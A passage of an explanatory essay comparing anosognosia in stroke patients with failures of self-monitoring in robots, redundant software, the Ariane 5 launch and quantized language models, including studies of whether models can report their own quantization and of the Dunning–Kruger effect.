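| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.7 |
| −0.31 | −0.309 | −0.3 |
| 0.12 | 0.121 | 0.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.022 | 0 |

The loss of ability is often small. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that 4-bit quantization cut the memory one large model needed from 148 to 54 GB, while its accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.1%.

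Quantization is well suited to testing self-assessment because researchers know exactly which weights changed and by how much. They can also ask the intact and degraded models the same question, whereas neurologists rarely have test results from before a patient's stroke.

### Asking the models directly

Izawa and colleagues took four models with 8 to 32 billion weights and compared the original 16-bit version of each with 8-bit and 4-bit versions made by several methods. They asked each version whether anything inside it had been modified, whether its weights were quantized, and whether the weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. Each question came in 240 wordings, with the answer options in varying order. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning, so the models had to answer at once.

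A model might tend to answer "quantized" whatever its condition, so its answers need to be compared with those of the 16-bit version. Similarly, how often a person reports seeing a light means little without knowing how often they report one when none is shown. The 8-bit versions answered much like the 16-bit ones. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed, and the results varied widely between quantization methods.

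Even the increase in Qwen3-8B could come from a bias toward one answer letter rather than from detecting quantization. Khan and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization made a much smaller model far more likely to pick the same letter regardless of the order of the options. Suppose an intact model answers "quantized" 20% of the time, and quantization makes it always choose option A. If "quantized" is option A in half the wordings, the rate rises to 50% even though the model has detected nothing.

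The researchers then showed the model one of its own answers to an ordinary question before asking the same three questions. Watching a video replay has helped some patients recognise their paralysis, but showing the models their own text did not consistently help them.

### Little trace in the text, a clear trace inside

To test whether the text contained any evidence of quantization, Izawa and colleagues collected answers to 3,000 questions from the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions. They fed the answers to the 16-bit model and trained a simple classifier on its internal activity to identify which version had written each answer. The classifier was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

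Training the 16-bit models themselves to judge the texts helped mainly when they could compare several:

| Task | Chance | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the bit-width behind one text | 33% | 33–35% | 35–39% |
| Pick the text with a given bit-width from two | 50% | 49–50% | 58–64% |
| Pick it from three | 33% | 34–38% | 61–63% |

When given three texts, the trained models identified the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time but still confused the other two. They could recognise the poorer text when they could compare it with better ones, but rarely on its own.

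The comparison with video replay puts the models at a disadvantage. A patient watching the video knows that a healthy arm would have risen, but a model shown one of its own answers has no example of what its intact version would have written and no indication of whether the answer is right.

The internal activity was much more informative. Izawa and colleagues gave the three versions identical questions and trained another classifier on the activity at the end of each question. It performed at chance on the input layer, which they had not quantized, and was almost 100% accurate immediately after the first quantized layer. Its accuracy fell in the last third of the layers but stayed above 80%. The overall strength of the activity gave an accuracy of at most about 60%, so most of the trace was in the activity's pattern.

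### Why a readable trace is not a monitor

A classifier can find traces of a change even in an untrained network. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activity during one of nine sentences, then trained a classifier to identify the sentence from activity at the end of the prompt. When the model's weights were random, the classifier was right 37% of the time, where chance is 11%. A model with random weights cannot have learned to monitor itself, so the trace exists because a change in one place affects later activity.

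The classifier in the quantization experiment also had an advantage over the models because it learned from labelled examples of all three versions. A quantized model has only its own current activity, and without a record of its earlier activity for comparison, a change is hard to detect.

Models do better when the disturbance is local. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, showed eight models two sentences and disturbed the activations for one of them by adding random noise or setting random parts to zero. When the disturbance was strong enough, all eight, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, identified the disturbed sentence with about 80% accuracy or better. Most of the models could also report strong noise when there was only one sentence, but the rest of the prompt was still undisturbed and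 could serve as a comparison, whereas quantization affects every sentence alike.

### Training a model to report its bit-width

Izawa and colleagues next tried to teach the models to use the internal trace. They trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, to work with all three versions while keeping the original weights fixed. The prompts were identical across versions, so only the internal activity could indicate which answer was correct.

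Accuracy passed 90% within about 600 training steps and later reached 100%, including on wordings the researchers had kept out of training. When they repeated the training with three identical 16-bit copies, accuracy stayed at chance, so the adapter must have been using differences between the versions.

But the models had not learned to recognise quantization in general. The quantized versions used in training came from a method called GPTQ. When the researchers made 8-bit versions with two other methods, the models always answered "16-bit". Even changing the number of weights in each GPTQ group sharply reduced accuracy, and training on two methods did not solve the problem. After training, even the intact models were more likely to report that they were modified or quantized.

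The adapter had learned which label to give each familiar pattern, much as a robot's failure detector may recognise only the kinds of failure it was trained on. Izawa and colleagues suggest training a model to remember its normal activity and report departures from it. That would be closer to a comparator and might work for quantization methods the model had never encountered.

### Which part of the monitoring is missing

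A patient can fail to report a failure because input is lost, the monitor is damaged, or a result is not delivered. Lost input fits the experiments with text, which contained almost no evidence of quantization, but not the internal trace, which the classifier could still detect in the late layers.

Quantization probably did not break a monitor, since the intact models could not reliably report their bit-width. More likely, this information passed through the model without any process checking it. A monitor might instead have produced a result that never reached the model's answers. That seems closer than a broken monitor, because the information was inside the model and missing from its answers, but these experiments give no sign that a monitor produced any result. Izawa and colleagues also think that the models probably never developed the monitoring that a stroke destroys in a patient.

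The result is also weaker than blindsight. People with blindsight do better than chance when they have to choose, but the models could not reliably answer the bit-width question even though it was a forced choice.

### Whether the models had a deficit to notice

For most of their experiments on text and internal activity, Izawa and colleagues used a form of GPTQ that did little harm. These are its effects on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning:

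| Model | 16-bit score | Change at 8 bits | Change at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 | +0.1 | −4.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 | −0.2 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.1 | −0.1 | −1.3 |

Quantizing a model to 8 bits barely reduces its abilities. If the model then reports nothing wrong, it has failed to detect the change in its weights, but its report is still almost accurate about what it can do.

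Some other versions were badly impaired. Qwen3-32B lost 43 points with 4-bit round-to-nearest quantization, and Gemma lost 19 points with 8-bit AWQ, another quantization method. These versions are better candidates for anosognosia, but the main self-report results average them with versions that had lost almost nothing.

The questions were also more about the cause of the damage than its effects. A patient who knows that their arm is paralysed may not know which artery is blocked, but that isn't anosognosia. A model that lost an ability and remained just as confident in its answers would be a closer parallel to anosognosia.

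Khan and colleagues found something like this in Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model. At 4 bits, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 49% to 35%, but its confidence in the answers it chose did not fall correspondingly. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 33 percentage points. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, tested whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones, and found that for one model it did so roughly as well at about 5 bits as at 16 bits. Quantization may therefore harm calibration more than resolution, although the two studies used different models and amounts of quantization.

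A stronger test would use a model with a large but selective loss. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57% to 10% on arithmetic word problems at 3 bits, but only from 63% to 49% on a test of general knowledge. Researchers could ask both the 3-bit model and the intact model to predict their own arithmetic scores. If both predicted about 57%, the 3-bit model's self-assessment would reflect an ability it had lost, as when people with Alzheimer's disease describe their memory as it used to be. At 2 bits, the model scored no better than chance on general knowledge, so its predictions would mean little.

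### Evidence for and against introspection

The main evidence that language models can report their internal states comes from experiments in which researchers insert activity that represents a concept, such as bread, and ask the model whether it detects anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected the insertion and named the concept before writing anything that could have revealed it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma-3-27B detected 10.8% of insertions with no false alarms. After researchers removed a pattern of activity linked to refusing requests, it detected 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms. Unlike with quantization, the model seems to detect a change that it often doesn't report.

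In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that models may react to anything unusual. Four models often mistook an odd prompt for an insertion, even when told to distinguish the two. This counts against introspection in a strong sense, but a monitor that detected anything unusual could still help reveal damage. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found even less ability. Eight models could not tell whether someone had altered their activity, although classifiers could detect the change in the two models where Ferrara tried them. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but was less confident after an alteration, which resembles implicit awareness in patients.

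Studies also conflict on how well models predict their own behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that, after training, predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same behaviour could. But *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found that models were no better at judging the randomness setting used for their own text than the one used for another model's text.

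Studies may disagree partly because their methods differ. Rubin and colleagues found that a fully pretrained model identified the altered sentence 90% of the time when they made the change in the first layer, but only 38% of the time when they made it six layers later. A model's failure to report one kind of change is therefore weak evidence that it cannot report others.

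## How one fault can disable both an ability and its monitor

The patients, robots and language models differ in what a monitor would have needed and in how well the evidence identifies what went wrong.

| Case | What was lost | What a monitor needed | Why the self-assessment was wrong | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denied paralysis | Movement on one side of the body | Feedback from the limb, a prediction to check it against, and memory of earlier failures | Disputed: lost input in some patients, a damaged monitor or an undelivered result in others | Good that some patients still plan movements, weak on which later step fails |
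| Denied blindness | Sight | An expectation of sight, or memory of mishaps | Disputed: lost input, probably with further damage | Weak, mostly single cases |
| Korsakoff syndrome | New memories | A sense of what one would recognise | Damaged monitor | Fairly good, because other amnesic patients judged their memory normally |
| Alzheimer's disease | New memories | A lasting record of lapses | Disputed: a result that memory does not keep, or a damaged monitor | Moderate |
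| Blindsight | Normal sight, though some ability remained | A criterion suited to weak signals | Disputed: an undelivered result, a badly set monitor, or caution | Good that patients underrate themselves, weak on why |
| Robot with a faulty camera or network | Accurate perception | Evidence that the fault changes | Lost input, if the monitor reads only an image that looks normal | Follows from the design, but few experiments have tested it |
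| Quantized language model | Precision, and sometimes ability | A record of normal activity | Probably no monitor for this existed | Good that models did not report the change, weak on whether they misjudge lost abilities |

A single illness can remove an ability and its monitor in two ways. It can injure two separate parts of the brain, as Korsakoff syndrome probably does, since Shimamura and Squire found other amnesic patients who had lost memory but not the ability to monitor it. Or it can injure one part that both produces and monitors the ability, as Berti and her colleagues proposed for movement. Most people with an arm paralysed by a stroke know that it is paralysed, so this proposal can be right only if most such strokes spare the shared part. They could do so by cutting the fibres that run from the cortex to the spinal cord without damaging the areas that plan and check movements.

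### Why multiplying two failure rates goes wrong

Suppose a robot's vision fails on 1% of runs and its monitor misses 5% of failures. If the monitor's misses are independent of what caused the failure, 0.05% of runs fail unnoticed (0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005).

Now suppose that 20% of the failures have a cause, such as an overheated computer, that also disables the monitor. The monitor misses all of these and 5% of the rest:

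unnoticed failures = 0.01 × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.0024

The result is 0.24% of runs, almost five times as high, even though vision fails no more often than before and the monitor works as well as it did when it is running.

Making the monitor better at detecting ordinary failures hardly reduces the total:

| Failures that also disable the monitor | Other failures the monitor misses | Unnoticed failures in a million runs |
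|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 500 |
| 20% | 5% | 2,400 |
| 20% | 1% | 2,080 |
| 20% | 0% | 2,000 |
| 10% | 5% | 1,450 |

Halving the number of shared causes does more good than making the monitor perfect at everything else.

An engineer could easily test the monitor and miss the problem. Covering half the lens, pointing the camera at the sun and driving through fog all make vision fail while the computer keeps running. The monitor would catch 95% of these failures, and the engineer would conclude that only 0.05% of runs fail unnoticed.

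Records from normal use could be even more misleading. Of the 10,000 failures in a million runs, 7,600 set off a warning. If the records include only those failures, the monitor will seem never to miss one. To find the true miss rate, the engineer has to take a random sample of all runs, with or without a warning, and check it against an independent reference. Among 100 failures found this way, the monitor would have missed about 24 rather than 5.

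Medical evidence can be misleading in the same way. People suddenly blinded by eye injuries usually know they are blind. A researcher who studied only these people would overlook strokes that cause blindness and also damage whatever the patient would use to notice it.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The 20% in the example is invented, but software engineers have measured how often supposedly independent systems fail together. Two programs written for the same task can monitor each other, since at least one must be wrong if their answers differ, but this check fails when both make the same mistake. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its flaps and slats, the movable surfaces on its wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew could use backup procedures.

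Engineers had generally assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another program that had already passed several million.

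Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 127 expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The results for individual pairs show that a monitor's value depends heavily on what it is monitoring. Program 20 failed on fewer than 0.1% of all tests. Program 6, from the other university, failed on 1,149 tests, and program 20 was right on all but three of those, so it would have been an excellent check on program 6. But program 20 failed on all 323 of the tests that program 8 failed, when chance alone would have produced less than one joint failure, so it might have been useless as a check on program 8.

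When both programs failed the same test, comparing their results would still have revealed a problem if their wrong results differed. This could happen because Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing a test if any of 241 results was wrong. The comparison would therefore probably have missed only some of the joint failures.

The students made the same mistakes without copying from each other. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these. One program failed 231 times because of this mistake and another failed 37 times, always on tests that the first had also failed. Even the student with the most experience of this type of programming, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults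 with others.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. They suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, or that testing removes faults unique to one program more easily than shared ones. If the second explanation is right, ordinary testing makes the programs more reliable but increases the proportion of remaining faults that are shared.

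General overconfidence does not explain the result, because most of the programs were more reliable than the students expected. Their estimates of reliability ranged from 75% to 100%. A programmer can underestimate a program's reliability and still not know which of its faults also appear in someone else's program.

The experiment used one problem and short programs (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. Knight and Leveson concluded only that writing several versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence suggests. The question is practical again because language models make it cheap to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. If one model writes all the versions, we have less reason to expect independent mistakes than we did with 27 students.

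### The loss of Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other was running as a backup, with identical hardware and software. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) gives this sequence of events:

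1. Software for aligning the systems before launch kept running after lift-off. This had been useful on Ariane 4 but served no purpose on Ariane 5.
2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and a number related to that speed exceeded a limit in the software.
3. At 36.7 seconds, the backup system detected the error and shut down its processor, as the specification required.
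4. About 0.05 seconds later, the active system did the same for the same reason.
5. The active system sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which used it as flight data.
6. The main computer turned the engine nozzles sharply to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket swung round and broke apart.

A backup protects against random faults. If the main system and its backup each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a random fault during a flight, both would fail on about one flight in a million. But if they run identical software, a design error that stops one will usually stop the other.

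The error checks in both systems worked, but the main computer did not process the diagnostic data it received as a sign of failure. This is the clearest example of a monitor whose result does not reach the part of the system that needs it. According to one theory, patients who deny their paralysis make a similar error when they mistake a predicted movement for feedback from the arm. In both cases, something else takes the place of a measurement. The evidence for Ariane is much stronger, because investigators recovered both systems from the wreckage, read their memories and reproduced the failure in simulations.

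Engineers had tested the systems rigorously for environmental conditions, but never with Ariane 5's trajectory, which the specification did not include. In simulations of the whole flight, they replaced the two systems with other software. They had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error but protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They thought the other three, including the one that caused the failure, were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

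The processor was required to shut down after an error. The Inquiry Board attributed this requirement to a habit of designing only for random hardware failures, which a backup can handle. It recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data. That might have saved the flight, since the rocket did not need the software that caused the error. But a sensor that keeps sending data after an error should also mark the data as doubtful, or the failure could become harder to notice.

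### Whether the brain has one monitor or many

If the brain had a single general monitor, an injury that destroyed it should make a patient unaware of every deficit. If each function had its own monitor, the patient should be unaware only of deficits whose monitors the injury had damaged.

Patients are often unaware of one problem but aware of another. One of Babinski's patients complained of an old inflammation of a vein but was unaware of being paralysed. In 1986 Bisiach and colleagues examined people with recent right-hemisphere damage and found that 12 of 36 were unaware of their paralysis, while 28 of 32 were unaware of a visual defect. Azouvi and Peskine add in *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke* that a few of Bisiach's patients were severely unaware of their visual loss but fully or almost fully aware of their paralysis.

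Azouvi and colleagues found a similar difference in a larger study. Of 206 people with a right-hemisphere stroke, 17% were unaware of their paralysis and 46% of their visual problems. Unawareness of paralysis, unawareness of visual problems and unawareness of neglect in everyday life were only weakly correlated with each other.

These results do not rule out a single monitor, because some deficits may be harder to notice than others. For example, if a monitor needs 5 units of evidence to detect a deficit, and paralysis produces 8 units but blindness in half the visual field produces only 3, the patient will notice the paralysis but not the blindness. Short interviews also measure awareness imprecisely, which lowers the observed correlations, so weak correlations are weaker evidence against a single monitor than they seem.

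Patients who show the opposite pattern are harder to explain with a single monitor. Azouvi and Peskine report that Marcel and colleagues found dissociations in both directions between unawareness of paralysis, of lost sensation and of visual loss. But one monitor could still produce this result if it received different evidence in different patients. In someone who has lost all feeling in a paralysed arm, it might receive only 3 units of evidence about the paralysis, but 8 about the visual loss from repeated collisions with door frames. A double dissociation therefore shows that something is separate, but it could be the inputs rather than the monitors.

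Researchers can also use brain scans to look for a shared monitor. In *Network Localization of Awareness in Visual and Motor Anosognosia*, Kletenik, Gaudet and colleagues (2023) analysed 267 lesions in people with weakness or visual loss, only some of whom were aware of their deficit. They used scans of 1,000 healthy people to work out which regions are normally connected to each damaged area.

| Type of unawareness | Regions connected to the lesions |
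|---|---|
| Visual loss | Visual association cortex, which processes signals from V1, and the posterior cingulate |
| Paralysis or weakness | Insula, supplementary motor area and anterior cingulate |
| Both | Hippocampus and precuneus |

The researchers conclude that awareness of a deficit depends partly on a network specific to the function and partly on a shared network centred on memory. Kletenik explains in Medical Xpress (2023) that people recognise a visual deficit by comparing what they see now with information stored in memory, and that they need to update what they know about their own performance.

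If that is correct, the shared part may not be a monitor, strictly speaking. A patient could have working monitors for both sight and movement but be unable to remember the results or compare them with earlier ones. This would fit Levine's view that people have to discover their blindness from accumulated failures. It fits less well with H.M., who knew about his memory loss despite severe damage to the hippocampus. However, he was neither blind nor paralysed, and he had years to learn of the problem.

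The method cannot establish that a lesion disrupted a patient's hippocampus, only that the damaged area is connected to the hippocampus in healthy people. Some of the lesions also came from the study by Pacella and her colleagues, which had already linked denial of paralysis to the limbic system, so the two studies are not independent evidence that memory areas matter.

Pini, Bisio and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Visual and Motor Awareness in Human Parietal Cortex*, also found both specific and shared damage, but located the shared part elsewhere. Denial of blindness and denial of paralysis each involved damage to brain areas that support the lost function. In both, the damage also disrupted connections within a frontal and parietal network that helps control attention and combine the senses.

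*Visual and Motor Anosognosia*, an earlier summary of the research by Monai, Palacino and colleagues, describes an unusual comparison group for blindness. The researchers compared lesions from 16 published cases of Anton syndrome with lesions from people who were blind in only half the visual field. They copied each of these people's lesions onto the other side of the brain to simulate a patient with damage on both sides. Nobody knows whether a real patient with such damage would have been aware of being blind. The two studies agree that there is probably a shared component, but not on whether it mainly serves memory or attention.

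In *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, Gainotti offers a different explanation for why unawareness of several deficits often follows damage to the same side of the brain. He thinks that because language is usually on the left, the right hemisphere works more automatically and less consciously, so people are less likely to notice when one of its functions fails. He argues that the right hemisphere has no special system for self-awareness.

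This account predicts that patients will be less aware of neglect, which involves a failure of automatic attention, than of paralysis. Gainotti found five studies that examined awareness of paralysis and of neglect or visual defects in the same patients, and all five fit the prediction. In one study of 29 patients, all 17 with neglect were unaware of it, although the group as a whole was generally aware of its motor problems. In another, 8 of 17 patients were unaware that they left out parts of drawings, while 9 of 34 were unaware of their paralysis.

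But neglect may also be harder to notice for a simpler reason. A paralysed arm fails whenever its owner tries to use it, whereas people who do not attend to the left side of a page may never learn what they missed. The five studies cannot distinguish this explanation from Gainotti's. He also allows that neglect could cause some patients to overlook their paralysis.

A better test would use deficits that are equally easy to notice after damage to either side of the brain. Hemianopia comes close, because losing the left half of the visual field is about as severe as losing the right half. In the French study by Azouvi and colleagues and a companion study of left-hemisphere strokes, unawareness of visual problems was much more common after right-sided damage (46% against 10%). But Marcel and colleagues found it almost as common after left-sided damage. Neglect may explain part of the gap between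 46% and 10%, because it is more common after right-hemisphere strokes and could keep patients from noticing a visual loss on the left.

The inconsistent results for hemianopia leave Gainotti's account uncertain, but he also argues against locating self-awareness in the right hemisphere. When healthy people recall events from their own lives, brain scans show activity mainly in the left hemisphere, which should not happen if the right hemisphere had a special system for self-knowledge. But remembering a holiday differs from noticing that an arm has not moved, so different parts of the brain could be responsible.

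### Whether low skill hides itself in healthy people

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, proposed that in healthy people too, one gap in knowledge can cause both poor performance and the failure to notice it. They compared this with anosognosia. Writing a grammatical sentence, for example, requires the same knowledge as recognising one, so a person who lacks that knowledge will make mistakes and fail to see them. The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of the least skilled people to overrate themselves the most.

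In four studies, students took tests of humour, logic or grammar and estimated how well they had done compared with others. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. Students in the top quarter tended to underrate themselves.

This pattern can appear even if everyone judges themselves equally badly. In the humour study, students put themselves at the 66th percentile on average. Suppose that every student, whatever their ability, followed the same rule:

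self-rating = 66 + 0.2 × (true percentile − 50)

The 0.2 means that self-ratings follow ability only loosely.

| Group | True percentile | Self-rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 12 | 58 | +46 |
| Second quarter | 38 | 64 | +26 |
| Third quarter | 62 | 68 | +6 |
| Top quarter | 88 | 74 | −14 |

The bottom quarter in the humour study did put themselves at the 58th percentile. The match shows that this result doesn't require a special lack of insight among the least skilled. It doesn't prove that students follow this rule, because the 0.2 was chosen to fit.

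Kruger and Dunning recognised that extreme scores tend to go with less extreme self-ratings, which statisticians call regression to the mean. But they argued that regression alone would make the top and bottom groups equally inaccurate, whereas the bottom group was much further off. Under the rule above, imperfect self-knowledge adds about 30 points to the bottom group's rating and takes about 30 from the top group's, while general optimism adds 16 to both, so the bottom group is further off.

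Chance can exaggerate the pattern further. Overconfidence is measured by subtracting the test score from the self-rating, so a student who scores low through bad luck looks more overconfident. Students near the bottom of the scale also have little room to underestimate themselves. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) propose a statistical explanation for the whole pattern in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*.

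However, the results of the training experiment are hard to explain statistically. Students in the bottom quarter had solved an average of 0.3 out of 10 logic puzzles but thought they had solved more than five. Nineteen of them then received a short lesson in how to solve such puzzles and looked at their original answers again. Their estimate of their score fell from 5.3 to 1.0, while the estimate of 18 students who had no lesson rose from 5.8 to 6.3.

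The lesson clearly helped the students judge their answers, but this does not show that solving a puzzle and judging an answer are the same process. Anybody who has just learned the correct method can mark an old test. The students may have had a working monitor all along and lacked the information it needed. These puzzles also tend to have a tempting wrong answer, so a student who got nearly all of them wrong may have had good reason to feel confident.

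McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, separated the information available to a monitor from how well the monitor uses it. In their study, 151 university students and graduates attempted 48 visual puzzles that measured their skill, then another 90 on which they also rated their confidence in each answer. Because skill was measured on separate puzzles, bad luck on the second set could not create the Dunning-Kruger effect.

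The researchers measured how well people could solve the puzzles (d′) and how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones (meta-d′). Dividing the second by the first gives metacognitive efficiency:

efficiency = meta-d′ ÷ d′

Suppose one person has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.6, and another has a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 0.8. The second person is worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but both have an efficiency of 0.8, meaning they use the same proportion of the information they have.

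People with lower skill were worse at telling which of their answers were right (the correlation between d′ and meta-d′ was 0.66). But they used the available information about as efficiently as everyone else (the correlation between skill and efficiency was −0.13, not reliably different from zero). They were also less confident about individual answers. Yet when asked for an overall estimate at the end, the least skilled people overrated themselves the most, which is the usual pattern.

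A statistical analysis attributed this pattern almost entirely to differences in performance rather than in the quality of self-judgement, as one would expect if people of all abilities make similarly vague and optimistic estimates. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that solving a puzzle and judging the answer use the same information but different mechanisms. All the participants had some university education, so people with much lower ability might differ.

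Dunning still defends the effect. In a talk published as *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), he says that critics who call it an artefact overlook established ways of correcting for statistical noise. He is right that the pattern can survive such corrections, as it did in the puzzle experiment. But that experiment also shows that overestimation can be real without having the cause he and Kruger proposed.

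Kruger and Dunning's comparison with anosognosia is weakest for paralysis, the example they used. They did not expect their explanation to apply when knowing about a skill is separate from being able to perform it. A basketball coach may understand the game perfectly but be unable to dunk, and the coach knows this. Similarly, a person does not need to be able to move an arm to judge whether it has moved, so patients who deny their paralysis must have lost something more than movement.
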